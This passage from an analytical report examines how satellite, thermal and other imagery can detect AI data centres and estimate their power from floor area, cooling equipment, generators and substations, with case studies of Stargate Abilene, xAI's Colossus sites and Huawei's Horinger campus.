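That score is encouraging, but it does not show whether the model can tell a data centre from a warehouse, because none of the other classes is a warehouse or a factory. They are airports, railway stations, power plants, solar farms, substations, sewage works and water tanks, plus three that the researchers left out of the results. A model could do well by learning that a large, pale rectangle means a data centre, and it would then flag warehouses too. Every image also contains some kind of infrastructure, so the score does not show how the model would handle the ordinary buildings that make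 up most of a real search. The labels come from OpenStreetMap, and the researchers did not check the data-centre labels by hand.

Substations did poorly in the same benchmark, with F1 scores no higher than 0.46. The models had to distinguish transmission substations from distribution substations, which look almost identical at 10 m resolution, and many of the map labels were unclear, so the low scores don't mean that the models failed to detect substations. An analyst looking for a data centre needs to know only that a substation is there, not which type it is.

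In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released a classifier specifically for data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This fits the way cooling equipment changes with size, but four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. Finding every site above 10 MW is also of limited use in a search unless the false-alarm rate is low.

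None of these tests measures how well data halls can be distinguished from warehouses, and there appears to be no published test that does. In 2026, FAS described automated detection as still mainly conceptual. That seems too pessimistic for recognising a large data centre among other infrastructure, but fair for finding data centres in a region full of warehouses.

A proper test would need to include refrigerated warehouses, factories and empty halls as well as ordinary warehouses, and its data centres would need to include Amazon's standard buildings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05 per cent, researchers would need to test about 6,000 buildings that are not data centres and get no false alarms.

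### How Epoch AI finds sites

Epoch's analysts avoid most of the base-rate problem by starting with leads from company announcements, news, social media, commercial databases and their own earlier work on computing clusters. They then use images to help find each site's exact location and to study the site.

They had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they scanned the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in and recognised the buildings. While looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. If they cannot find a building in published images, they use AI tools to search for documents, such as permits, that give a more precise address.

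A tip helps so much because it raises the share of data halls among the buildings searched. In an invented example, news reports and recent construction narrow a search to 20 new buildings, two of which are data halls. With the same 95 per cent recall and 2 per cent false-alarm rate, precision would be 84 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its coverage has grown. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten used older Epoch data in which the listed sites held 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips.

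The 46 per cent is a share of computing capacity, not of sites, and it does not measure how well satellite searches work. Epoch's analysts focus on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. The missing 54 per cent therefore includes sites they chose not to pursue, as well as sites too obscure to appear in any news report or database. The analysts warn that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

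The same caution applies to chips whose location is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Chips with unknown owners could be in an undeclared data centre, but not knowing who owns them isn't evidence that such a data centre exists.

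### Thermal images

Thermal infrared sensors record heat radiation instead of reflected sunlight. They could help because a working data hall gives off a lot of heat and a dry warehouse very little. They might also distinguish a running hall from an empty one, which ordinary images cannot do.

The invented data centre from the first section has a roof of 10,000 m² and an IT power of 24 MW. If the heat from this power were spread evenly over the roof, it would come to 2,400 watts per square metre, more than twice the strength of direct midday sun. With only 10 MW of servers installed, it would be 1,000 watts per square metre. But the cooling system carries most of the heat away from the roof, so the hottest spots should be at the chillers. Cooling towers may look cooler than expected because evaporation removes much of the heat.

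Resolution has been the main obstacle. Landsat 8's thermal sensor has pixels about 100 m wide, so the example hall would cover about two. The British company SatVu launched a sharper thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its best resolution is 3.5 m, at which the hall would cover about 1,700 pixels. A row of chillers might then stand out from the roof, but single fans would not. Drones can get closer, and Epoch's analysts sometimes use thermal images from them to identify the exact type of cooling and power equipment.

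Few results have been published on data centres. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA programme that applies satellite data to health and air quality, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway examined Landsat thermal images of the QTS Atlanta 1 data centre from January to June 2022 and found that it was visibly warmer than its surroundings. They studied only this site and did not compare it with a warehouse of similar size. A large, dark warehouse roof can also be warmer than the trees and houses around it on a sunny morning, so the images do not show that the servers caused the difference.

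Several other things can mislead an analyst:

- Bare metal roofs emit little infrared radiation and can look colder than they are.
- Good insulation hides the heat inside a building.
- Factories, bakeries and heated greenhouses are warm for other reasons.
- Refrigerated warehouses give off heat through their condensers, much as data centres do through their chillers.
- A data hall that is idle when the satellite passes may look empty.

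Images taken some hours after sunset reduce the effect of sunlight. Repeated images also help, because a data centre usually gives off heat around the clock, while a factory may close at weekends. FAS suggests that a sensor as sharp as HotSat-2's could detect halls, chillers and substations, but leaves the testing to future research. A useful test would compare working data halls with empty ones and with warehouses of the same size on the same night. Until someone does this, heat is modest evidence that a building is a data centre as declared, and a lack of heat is weak evidence that it isn't.

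### AI and other computing

Future agreements may cover AI data centres specifically, which raises the harder question of whether images can distinguish them from other data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are sceptical about using images to find either kind.

They argue that a government could divide a large AI project among many sites, for example by spreading 100,000 chips over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, and they doubt that anyone could reliably find sites of that size. They also point out that data centres with AI chips do not look distinctive from outside, and that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power consumption in 2024. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards and monitor data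 centres as a supplement.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about large sites. They conclude that data centres above 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their position differs less from Scher and Thiergart's than it seems to. A 6 MW site falls in the gap in Clymer's sample, where there is no evidence either way. Scher and Thiergart are also worried about a state hiding its data centres, and finding those is much harder than checking a building whose operator has given its address. Their doubts are persuasive for a search for hidden sites but matter little for a declared 50 MW site.

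Distinguishing AI data centres from those used for other computing looks less promising. The newest AI chips often need liquid cooling, and Scher and Thiergart accept that this might change how the equipment outside looks. But some powerful AI chips use air cooling, and other servers can use liquid cooling. No published test has shown that an analyst can tell the two kinds of data centre apart in satellite images.

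Large size suggests an AI data centre, since the largest new sites are mostly for AI, but cryptocurrency mines can also be large. US officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest are up to 500 MW. Mines also need cooling and substations, but they usually have less reason to buy backup generators, because an interruption costs them only some income. A missing row of generators may therefore be a clue that a site is a mine.

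Analysts identify an AI data centre mainly from sources other than satellite images. Epoch's analysts infer which chips a site probably uses from its owner, its opening date and estimates of which companies have bought which chips. They still often cannot tell which AI company is renting the computers or how much of the site it uses. Even if an operator truthfully declared a data hall, the best available image would not show whether the servers inside were training an AI model or storing photographs.

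## Estimating power from floor area

Once an analyst has measured a building and decided that it is probably a data hall, the quickest way to estimate its power is to multiply its floor area by a typical power density:

power (kW) = floor area (m²) × power density (kW/m²)

The area comes from the roof outline and the number of storeys. The density has to come from other data centres whose area and power are already known, and is much less certain than the area. Tracing every edge of the 200 by 102 m example building half a metre too far out raises the power estimate by 1.5 per cent, while using a density from the wrong kind of data centre can make the estimate several times too high or too low.

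### Matching the density to the area

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, use the formula in an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide. They multiply computer-room area by IT power density, then apply a PUE to include cooling and losses. They use this method only for sites where they have neither a reliable power figure nor a rack count.

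An analyst cannot see the computer rooms in a satellite image, so they need a density that relates facility power to gross floor area. This gives the same estimate as a density based on computer-room area if the assumptions match. Suppose the example building has one storey, so its gross floor area is 20,400 m², and computer rooms fill 40 per cent of it. At an assumed 3 kW of IT power per square metre of computer room, the servers can draw 24.5 MW. A peak PUE of 1.3 raises that to 31.8 MW of facility power, which is 1.56 kW per square metre of gross floor area.

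### A typical density for American hyperscale sites

The figure of 1.56 kW/m² is also the median that Guidi and colleagues found for hyperscale data centres in the United States. They had building areas for 403 of the 675 sites in Baxtel's directory, and the directory listed a power capacity for 397 of those 403. They treat these capacities as facility power.

The middle half of the sites had densities between 1.11 and 2.14 kW/m². The median capacity was 36 MW, and all the sites were operating between May 2024 and April 2025.

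Climate made little difference, even though hot sites need more cooling. The median density was 1.55 kW/m² in places that are hot all year, 1.60 where only the summers are hot, and 1.54 in cold places. Densities varied far more within each climate than between climates. Only 13 sites were in the always-hot group, so the result is weak evidence about the Gulf.

The type of data centre matters more. In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) earlier studied 2,132 American data centres of all types, with a median capacity of 4.5 MW. Excluding extreme values, they found an average of 91.75 watts per square foot, or 0.99 kW/m². The average for the hyperscale sites was 1.63 kW/m², about 65 per cent higher. An analyst who mistakes an ordinary colocation building for a hyperscale one will therefore tend to overestimate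 its power.

### The example building and Ajman

At the hyperscale median, the example building has a facility power of about 32 MW:

20,400 m² × 1.56 kW/m² = 31,824 kW

The middle half of the densities gives a range of 23 to 44 MW for the example building. Half of all hyperscale sites have densities outside that middle half, so the range is not a margin of error in the usual sense. If the densities follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the median and quartiles well, 95 per cent of sites would lie between about 0.6 and 4.0 kW/m², and the range for the building would be 12 to 83 MW. This wider range is also approximate, because the published median and two quartiles cannot confirm the shape of the distribution at its extremes.

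All these figures double if the building has two equal storeys.

To convert capacity into annual energy use, Guidi and colleagues assume that a site's average draw over a year is between 48 and 70 per cent of its capacity, with 58 per cent as their central figure. For a 32 MW building, that implies 134 to 195 gigawatt-hours a year. An analyst could compare an operator's declared annual energy use with this range, but all the uncertainty in the density would also apply to the range.

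Khazna declares 100 MW of IT capacity on 100,000 m² for Ajman, or 1.0 kW/m². The American figures are for facility power, so the two aren't directly comparable. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the Ajman site would have 140 MW of facility power, or 1.4 kW/m², which is quite ordinary by American standards. Without this conversion, Ajman would fall below the American median and just below the middle half. If the 100,000 m² is the plot rather than the floor area, the building would be smaller and its power density higher.

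### How well floor area predicts power

Guidi and colleagues built a regression model to estimate the six capacities missing from their sample. Its inputs are building area, climate and the regional grid operator. The model is a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by those before it. For example, a tree might separate buildings larger than 25,000 m² from smaller ones, then split the larger group by region.

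The researchers hid some of the known capacities and tested how well the model predicted them. An R² of 0 on this test means the model did no better than guessing the average capacity for every site.

| Sites hidden from the model | R² | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.81 | 12.5 MW | 8.1 MW |
| A random 15%, repeated many times | 0.49 | 20.0 MW | 10.4 MW |
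| Whole grid regions | 0.67 | 18.0 MW | 12.3 MW |
| Whole states | 0.61 | 18.4 MW | 11.8 MW |
| Whole climate categories | 0.28 | 27.2 MW | 13.5 MW |

The R² of 0.81 comes from a single test on about 60 sites, which the researchers present only as an illustration. With so few sites, the result depends heavily on which ones are in the test. An error of 120 MW at one site would raise the root-mean-square error from 12.5 to about 20 MW and the average absolute error from 8 to about 10 MW. Both would then be close to the results from repeated splits, so a few very large errors could explain most of the difference.

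The model gets a better R² when predicting an entire unfamiliar grid region than when predicting random sites, which seems odd because random sites often have a neighbour from the same campus in the training data. The average absolute error is higher for unfamiliar regions, as expected, at 12.3 MW compared with 10.4 MW for random sites. Only the measures based on squared errors improve, and a handful of unusual sites can dominate those.

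The model did worst on the climate test, which Guidi and colleagues regard as the best guide to how it would do on new sites in unfamiliar places. Since density hardly varies with climate, part of the problem may be too few training examples. The hot-summer group contains about 70 per cent of the sites, and if the researchers hid all of them at once, only about 110 remained for training.

An R² of 0.28 means that the squared errors were only 28 per cent smaller than if the model had predicted the average for every site. That is discouraging for an analyst checking one building in a country with no reference data. Guidi and colleagues reported an R² of 0.77 in 2024, with floor area by far the most important input. But capacities in that sample ranged from 0.04 to 325 MW, and a model can achieve a high R² over such a wide range largely by separating small sites from large ones.

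These tests are the closest thing to a published trial of the area-to-power method, but they test the full model. Multiplying area by a single power density would probably be no more accurate.

### Weaknesses in the reference data

The 397 capacities come from Baxtel, which compiles its directory from news reports, satellite images, site audits and contact with operators, and none of them is a meter reading. If operators exaggerate their capacity in public, the typical density will be too high, and an analyst who uses it to test another exaggerated figure may find nothing wrong. A similar problem would arise if anyone had estimated some of the listed capacities from the size of the building.

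Directories and companies also do not always say whether a capacity is IT power or facility power. Guidi and colleagues treat every capacity as facility power. If the directory's figures were for IT power, the true median would be higher, at 1.9 to 2.2 kW/m², assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

Using a building's outline in place of its floor area makes a two-storey building look twice as dense as it is. This probably has little effect on the median, because only 11 of the 403 buildings relied on an outline if all 392 with a floor area in the directory stayed in the final sample. The study also describes filling in a few missing areas with the regional average before fitting the model, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that all 403 areas were complete.

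A bigger limitation is that the sample mixes cloud and AI data centres, and the researchers could not tell them apart. They believed that specialised AI sites were still relatively few, so the median mostly describes cloud buildings from early 2025 and before. To check the median, they cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that average density would rise from 1.74 to 1.89 kW/m² by 2027. Some of the largest AI projects have far exceeded those densities.

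### Recent AI buildings

Published figures for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, allow a comparison. Crusoe (2025), the company building it, reported a combined area of 980,000 square feet and a capacity of more than 200 MW for the first two buildings, and about 4 million square feet and 1.2 GW for all eight. According to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, the 200 MW is IT capacity, whereas the 1.2 GW appears to be for the whole site.

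The Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is much denser as planned. Related Digital's *Saline Township*, the developer's project page, describes three single-storey buildings of 550,000 square feet each. Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) gives the site's power as 1,383 MW. These figures are still plans, since Oracle (2026) described the campus as under construction in June. Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, lists a similar power of 1,400 MW but a larger area of 2.2 million square feet.

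The last column of the table shows the facility power that an analyst would estimate from the median of 1.56 kW/m².

| Site | Floor area | Published power | Density | Estimate from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | 91,000 m² | Over 200 MW of IT power | Over 2.2 kW/m² | 142 MW |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 372,000 m² | 1,200 MW of facility power | 3.2 kW/m² | 580 MW |
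| Saline, developer's area | 153,000 m² | 1,383 MW of facility power | 9.0 kW/m² | 239 MW |
| Saline, Cleanview's figures | 204,000 m² | 1,400 MW, kind not stated | 6.8 kW/m² | 319 MW |

The two Abilene densities differ less than they appear to. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the first two buildings would have at least 2.6 to 3.1 kW/m² of facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's current IT power at about 824 MW. That is 2.2 kW/m² across all eight buildings, the same IT density as in the first two.

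The median density would have understated Abilene's power by half and Saline's by a factor of 5.8. Even the top of the rough 95 per cent range, 4.0 kW/m², gives less than half of Saline's power. Part of the gap may be spare capacity, because a utility can agree to supply more than the buildings will use at first. But Related Digital says the campus will deliver more than 1 GW, and 1 GW alone would be 6.5 kW/m².

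### Denser racks under the same roof

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the racks, and the amount of heat the air can carry away limits how much power each rack can use. Direct-to-chip liquid cooling, which Crusoe uses in Abilene, pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so the operator can fit much more computing power into each rack.

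In a hypothetical case, the example building starts with 2,400 air-cooled racks of 10 kW each, for 24 MW of IT power. The operator then replaces a quarter of them with liquid-cooled racks of 100 kW each. This more than triples the IT power to 78 MW, with the same number of racks on the same floor. Any power estimate based on the roof outline stays the same because the outline has not changed.

Racks occupy only a small part of an AI building's floor, according to Crusoe's figures. Crusoe says that each of its Abilene buildings can run up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips, and 50,000 racks would get only 2 kW each in a 100 MW building, so the company almost certainly means 50,000 chips. That is about 694 racks, each with roughly 144 kW and 66 m² of floor area. A rack takes up about one square metre. The rest of the floor has to hold aisles, pipes, electrical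 equipment and offices, but there is plainly room to increase the power without a larger building.

According to Crusoe (2026), two new buildings in Abilene will each provide 336 MW of IT power, compared with about 100 MW in each of the first two, to support the denser racks that newer chips require. If the new buildings had the same floor area as the first two, they would have 7.4 kW of IT power per square metre.

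Power can also rise at an existing site. According to FAS, xAI's Colossus data centre, in an old factory in Memphis, was receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025, and the company had asked for another 150 MW. An estimate based on the factory's roof would be the same at 150 MW or 300 MW. But the extra power would need more transformers and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors.

### Where floor area is useful

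Floor area gives the order of magnitude of a conventional cloud building's power. It can distinguish a 3 MW site from a 30 MW one, but usually not 30 MW from 45 MW. For an AI building, it gives a rough lower estimate, and only if the building is full.

The method is proportionally more accurate for the combined capacity of many sites than for a single site, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the repeated random tests, the model's root-mean-square error was 20 MW per site, about half the average site's capacity, but its average error was only 0.27 MW. If the errors at 100 such sites were independent, the typical error in their combined capacity would be about 200 MW out of 4,000, or 5 per cent. Errors that all the sites share do not cancel, so applying the power density of cloud data centres to new AI halls would give a total that was much too low, however many halls there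 were.

Researchers already use floor area in this way. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a study of data centres and power grids, fills in missing capacities at Korean sites with a regression on computer-room area, local market and year of development. It then scales the sites to match a national total for electricity demand, so an error in power density of the same percentage at every site would not affect the result. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, compares the total building area of data centres in each US county with the power plants built there, which requires no density.

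For a single declaration, floor area is most useful for catching figures that make no physical sense. If an operator declared 300 MW for the example building, the density would be 14.7 kW/m², well above even the highest figure for Saline, and the analyst could reasonably ask whether the declaration covered several buildings. Mistakes in units also stand out. If the building's area were entered in square feet but labelled as square metres, its apparent density would fall from 1.56 to 0.14 kW/m².

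A very low density is weaker evidence of an error, because the operator of a half-empty hall may be truthfully declaring its installed IT power.

Better reference data would narrow the plausible range. The European Commission receives both total floor area and IT power for each reporting site, so it could publish typical power densities by age and size without identifying anyone. Because these figures would be based on declarations, they would need checking against meters at a sample of sites. The Commission would also have to update them every year, since AI buildings are changing quickly.

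Until such figures exist, floor area alone will not be enough to confirm or rule out many declarations. If the operator of the example building declared 100 MW, the density would be 4.9 kW/m², which is three times the hyperscale median but well below what Oracle and its partners plan for Saline. The analyst would have to check whether there is enough cooling and electrical equipment outside the building to support 100 MW.

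## Estimating power from cooling units, generators and substations

Suppose the operator of the example building declares 100 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment, most of which is outdoors, gives a better indication of whether this is true than the roof, which is not enough to verify the figure.

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, and the signals that leave the building carry a negligible amount. If the servers draw 100 MW, the cooling system has to remove about 100 MW of heat. Cooling equipment is expensive, so operators have good reason not to buy far more than they need. An estimate of how much heat the equipment can remove therefore gives a rough figure for the largest IT load the building can support.

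### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI uses a model that converts visible cooling equipment into megawatts. The analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, such as an air-cooled chiller or a cooling tower.
2. Count the units.
3. Count the fans on each unit, and measure their diameter and the space the unit takes up.
4. Read the capacity of one unit from a regression, which is a curve fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products.
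5. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power.
6. Multiply IT power by peak PUE to get facility power.

For air-cooled chillers, the regression predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. The last two steps are:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, and lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

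In an invented case, an analyst counts 40 chillers beside the example building and estimates that each can remove 1.65 MW of heat, for a combined capacity of 66 MW. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives 60 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 84 MW of facility power. The declared 100 MW of IT power would need about 67 such chillers.

Peak PUE affects only the last step, but it is often a guess. The default of 1.4 is based on two published figures for ordinary PUE, an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for data centres of at least 30 MW and 1.35 for a typical colocation site. The lower default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies is well above Google's average ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Air cooling tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, an overview of the 99 sites in the database, puts facility power 20 to 50 per cent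 above IT power. Using 1.4 where 1.2 is correct overstates facility power by 17 per cent and leaves IT power unchanged.

The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, and it would also fail for a site that sends its heat into a river or a district heating network.

### The Omaha check

The model's worked example is Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, where one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these dimensions, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

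The water flow in the site's permit can be used to check the model's estimate. It corresponds to 211.7 MW of heat by the conversion shown earlier, and the model's figure is only 0.6 per cent lower. This close agreement is partly luck, because a small error in measuring the fans would change the estimate by much more. If capacity rises with the area of the fan opening, measuring the diameter one 30 cm pixel too wide would add 11 per cent.

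The amount of heat removed is also somewhat uncertain, because the permit gives only the flow of water. The standard conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by only 4°C, the same flow would remove about 152 MW of heat.

Converting this cooling capacity to IT power with an overhead between 1 and 1.2 would give the building 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists less than half that, 79 MW for each of three buildings, and does not explain the difference. Spare towers, or towers sized for the hottest and most humid days, could account for some of it. The permit is good evidence that the analysts read the towers correctly, but a building can evidently have far more cooling than its servers need.

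### The model's errors

According to the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The same unit removes more or less heat depending on operating conditions, such as the outside temperature.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where its analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. Where they had other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of those values.

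The second result is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because the analysts tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Its largest error was greater before the tuning. A fair test would apply the finished model to sites not used in the tuning. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so a model could match them and still be wrong.

A further analysis gives a more cautious figure, suggesting that 80 per cent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, 95 per cent of estimates would be within a factor of about 1.7. The equivalent factor for the floor-area method was about 2.6, so counting cooling units is clearly more accurate.

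Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. The analysts mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. A cooling tower removes a lot of heat by evaporating water, so one Omaha fan can provide about as much cooling as nine of the 1.65 MW chillers in the invented case. A dry unit relies on air alone, so it needs much more fan area for the same capacity.

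The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. Floor area was too imprecise to give a good estimate of Fairwater's power, but it was enough to reveal a large error. A similar mistake about a few units on a large roof might have produced a believable total.

Software can count the units, but not yet reliably enough to replace a person checking a single site. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* tested a neural network on a city centre with an estimated 18.6 MW of cooling, less than the capacity of one Omaha tower. The network found 87 per cent of that capacity, and 77 per cent of its detections were correct.

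### Chip numbers and the Abilene estimates

If an operator has disclosed how many chips a building holds, an analyst can estimate IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in its server. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the power used by the remaining IT equipment. Epoch AI considers this method more trustworthy than the cooling model, but the necessary figures are harder to get.

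For the Stargate site in Abilene, analysts compared chip-based estimates with company reports and cooling equipment, and settled on 147 MW of facility power per building. Eight such buildings would need 1,176 MW, very close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe announced. At 190 MW each, the highest of the six estimates, they would need 1,520 MW.

The chip formula gives a similar answer. Crusoe's figure is 50,000 chips per building, and server power is about 1.9 kW per chip in a company filing for another site with the same kind of chip. With these inputs, the IT power would be 109 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility power would be 152 MW.

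This agreement supports the estimated size of the site, but it would be weaker evidence if the operator were dishonest, because the chip number and some of the direct reports come from the companies involved. If a company exaggerated its chips and its megawatts by the same proportion, those estimates would still agree. False statements would not change the estimate based on the cooling equipment.

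### Colossus 2

xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis offers a better test of the cooling method, because two groups counted its chillers before the company published detailed figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, from a research firm that covers the chip industry, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 121 on 8 September. Both put their capacity at about 200 MW, or roughly 1.65 MW per chiller.

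SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later stated in its stock-market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 chips and approximately 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power, and multiplying by the factor of 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. The estimate from the chillers was about 16 per cent lower. Part of the difference may reflect a real increase in capacity, since the cluster went into operation around 19 October and xAI could have added chillers before then.

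The same method helped to test Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 was a 1 GW site. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch's analysts estimated that the site had about 350 MW of cooling and concluded that this was too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. At 1.9 kW of server power per chip, that many chips would draw about 1,050 MW, three times the estimated cooling capacity. Even if the estimate was too low by a factor of two, the site would have been well short of 1 GW.

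The filing supports that conclusion. It describes a second cluster with 220 MW of compute power, which the analysts match to equipment in place by April. The two clusters total 490 MW of IT power, about half of what Musk had claimed three months earlier.

The filing described a further expansion of more than 400 MW, which would bring server power to at least 830 MW and IT power to about 946 MW. By June the site had grown considerably, and the analysts estimated about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the power generation. June was a weaker test than the chiller counts of the previous summer because the analysts were checking whether the company had completed an expansion it had already described, so they knew roughly what figure to expect.

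### Generators and substations

Backup generators and substations provide a check that does not depend on the cooling model. In the example building, 100 MW of IT power with a peak PUE of 1.4 would mean 140 MW of facility power. Backing up the whole site with 3 MW generators would require 47 of them, plus any spares.

A full set of generators supports a declaration of large power capacity, because few operators would pay for that many without needing them. Having few generators is weaker evidence against such a declaration, because a site with 12 might be small, or it might be large and able to tolerate interruptions.

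Power capacity is harder to estimate from substations. At xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus, the local utility had published a map giving the capacities of two of the three substations as 8 MW and 150 MW. The analyst at FAS saw that the third was about the same size as the 150 MW one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility broadly confirmed this in May 2025, when it announced that a new substation was under construction for the extra 150 MW xAI had requested. The estimate depended on knowing the capacity of a neighbouring substation, because the third substation's area alone would have been a poor guide to its power.

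The table lists several other figures for Colossus, which measure different things. They come from FAS, Cleanview and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which uses the site's newer name.

| Evidence | Power | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility statements on the three substations | 300 MW | Grid supply to the whole site |
| 12 gas turbines in satellite images, at 16.5 MW each | 198 MW | Generation on the site |
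| Cooling equipment | 200–500 MW | Broad range for the site's capacity |
| Epoch AI's current estimate, which follows reported chip numbers | 340 MW | IT power |
| Anthropic's announcement that it would rent the site | More than 300 MW | Probably IT power |

The range from the cooling equipment is in line with the expected 300 MW, as FAS says, but it would be equally in line with 220 MW or 480 MW, so the agreement is weak support for either the estimate or the declaration. The expected 300 MW is also only the site's grid supply, not its total power.

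At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 340 MW of IT power requires 408 to 476 MW of facility power. The grid cannot supply that alone, but the grid and turbines together provide about 500 MW. An analyst who relied only on the substations would have estimated 214 to 250 MW of IT power, which is 26 to 37 per cent too low if 340 MW is correct.

Cleanview also counts 119 large batteries on the site, with an output of roughly 120 MW. Adding them to the total would be a mistake, because they can cover a short peak but have to recharge from the grid or the turbines.

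A single image can mislead when a site is replacing its cooling equipment. In September 2025 xAI was removing air-cooled chillers at Colossus and adding large cooling towers, and by February 2026 it had disconnected or removed all the chillers. An analyst who added the capacity of the chillers and towers together in an image from autumn 2025 could have counted the same cooling capacity twice.

### Huawei's Horinger site

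All the American estimates benefit from permits, utility statements or company filings. China has far fewer public documents, so estimates there rely more on the images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch's cooling model to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones, each with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so a power estimate based on floor area would give every building about the same capacity. But in an image from 18 August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it had no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the South zone had many more units. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so it did not appear that more was about to be delivered to the North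 buildings. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out.

The model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones. Two signs in the images helped indicate which of them were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above at least one cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured edges, or "ghosts", which appear when blades are moving because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

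Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the date each building opened and the site's total IT power at that point. Each building's power in the table is the increase in that total when it opened.

| Building | Zone | IT power | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 42 MW | Moving fans, June 2025; apparent vapour, March 2026 |
| 4 | South | 45 MW | Moving fans and parked cars, May 2026 |
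| 5 | South | 83 MW | Moving fans, August 2026 |
| 2 | West | 46 MW | None yet; expected to open in December 2026 |

A building can look finished long before it works at full capacity. Building 4's structure was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. By March 2026 the towers were in place, but a crane still stood over the building and no vapour was visible. The first clear signs of operation came in May, 15 months after the structure was finished.

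The four buildings in the table add up to 216 MW rather than 286 MW because the analysts reduced the capacity to match a report that put rack occupancy in the wider Horinger New Area at about 76 per cent. This adjustment is sensible, but nothing in the images supports it, and an average for the area may not apply to Huawei's buildings. Excluding Building 2, which is not yet open, the operating IT power is 170 MW.

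Huawei could thus truthfully give any of three figures: 286 MW that the cooling can support, 216 MW with the reported share of racks in use, or 170 MW in the buildings already running. The largest is 68 per cent above the smallest.

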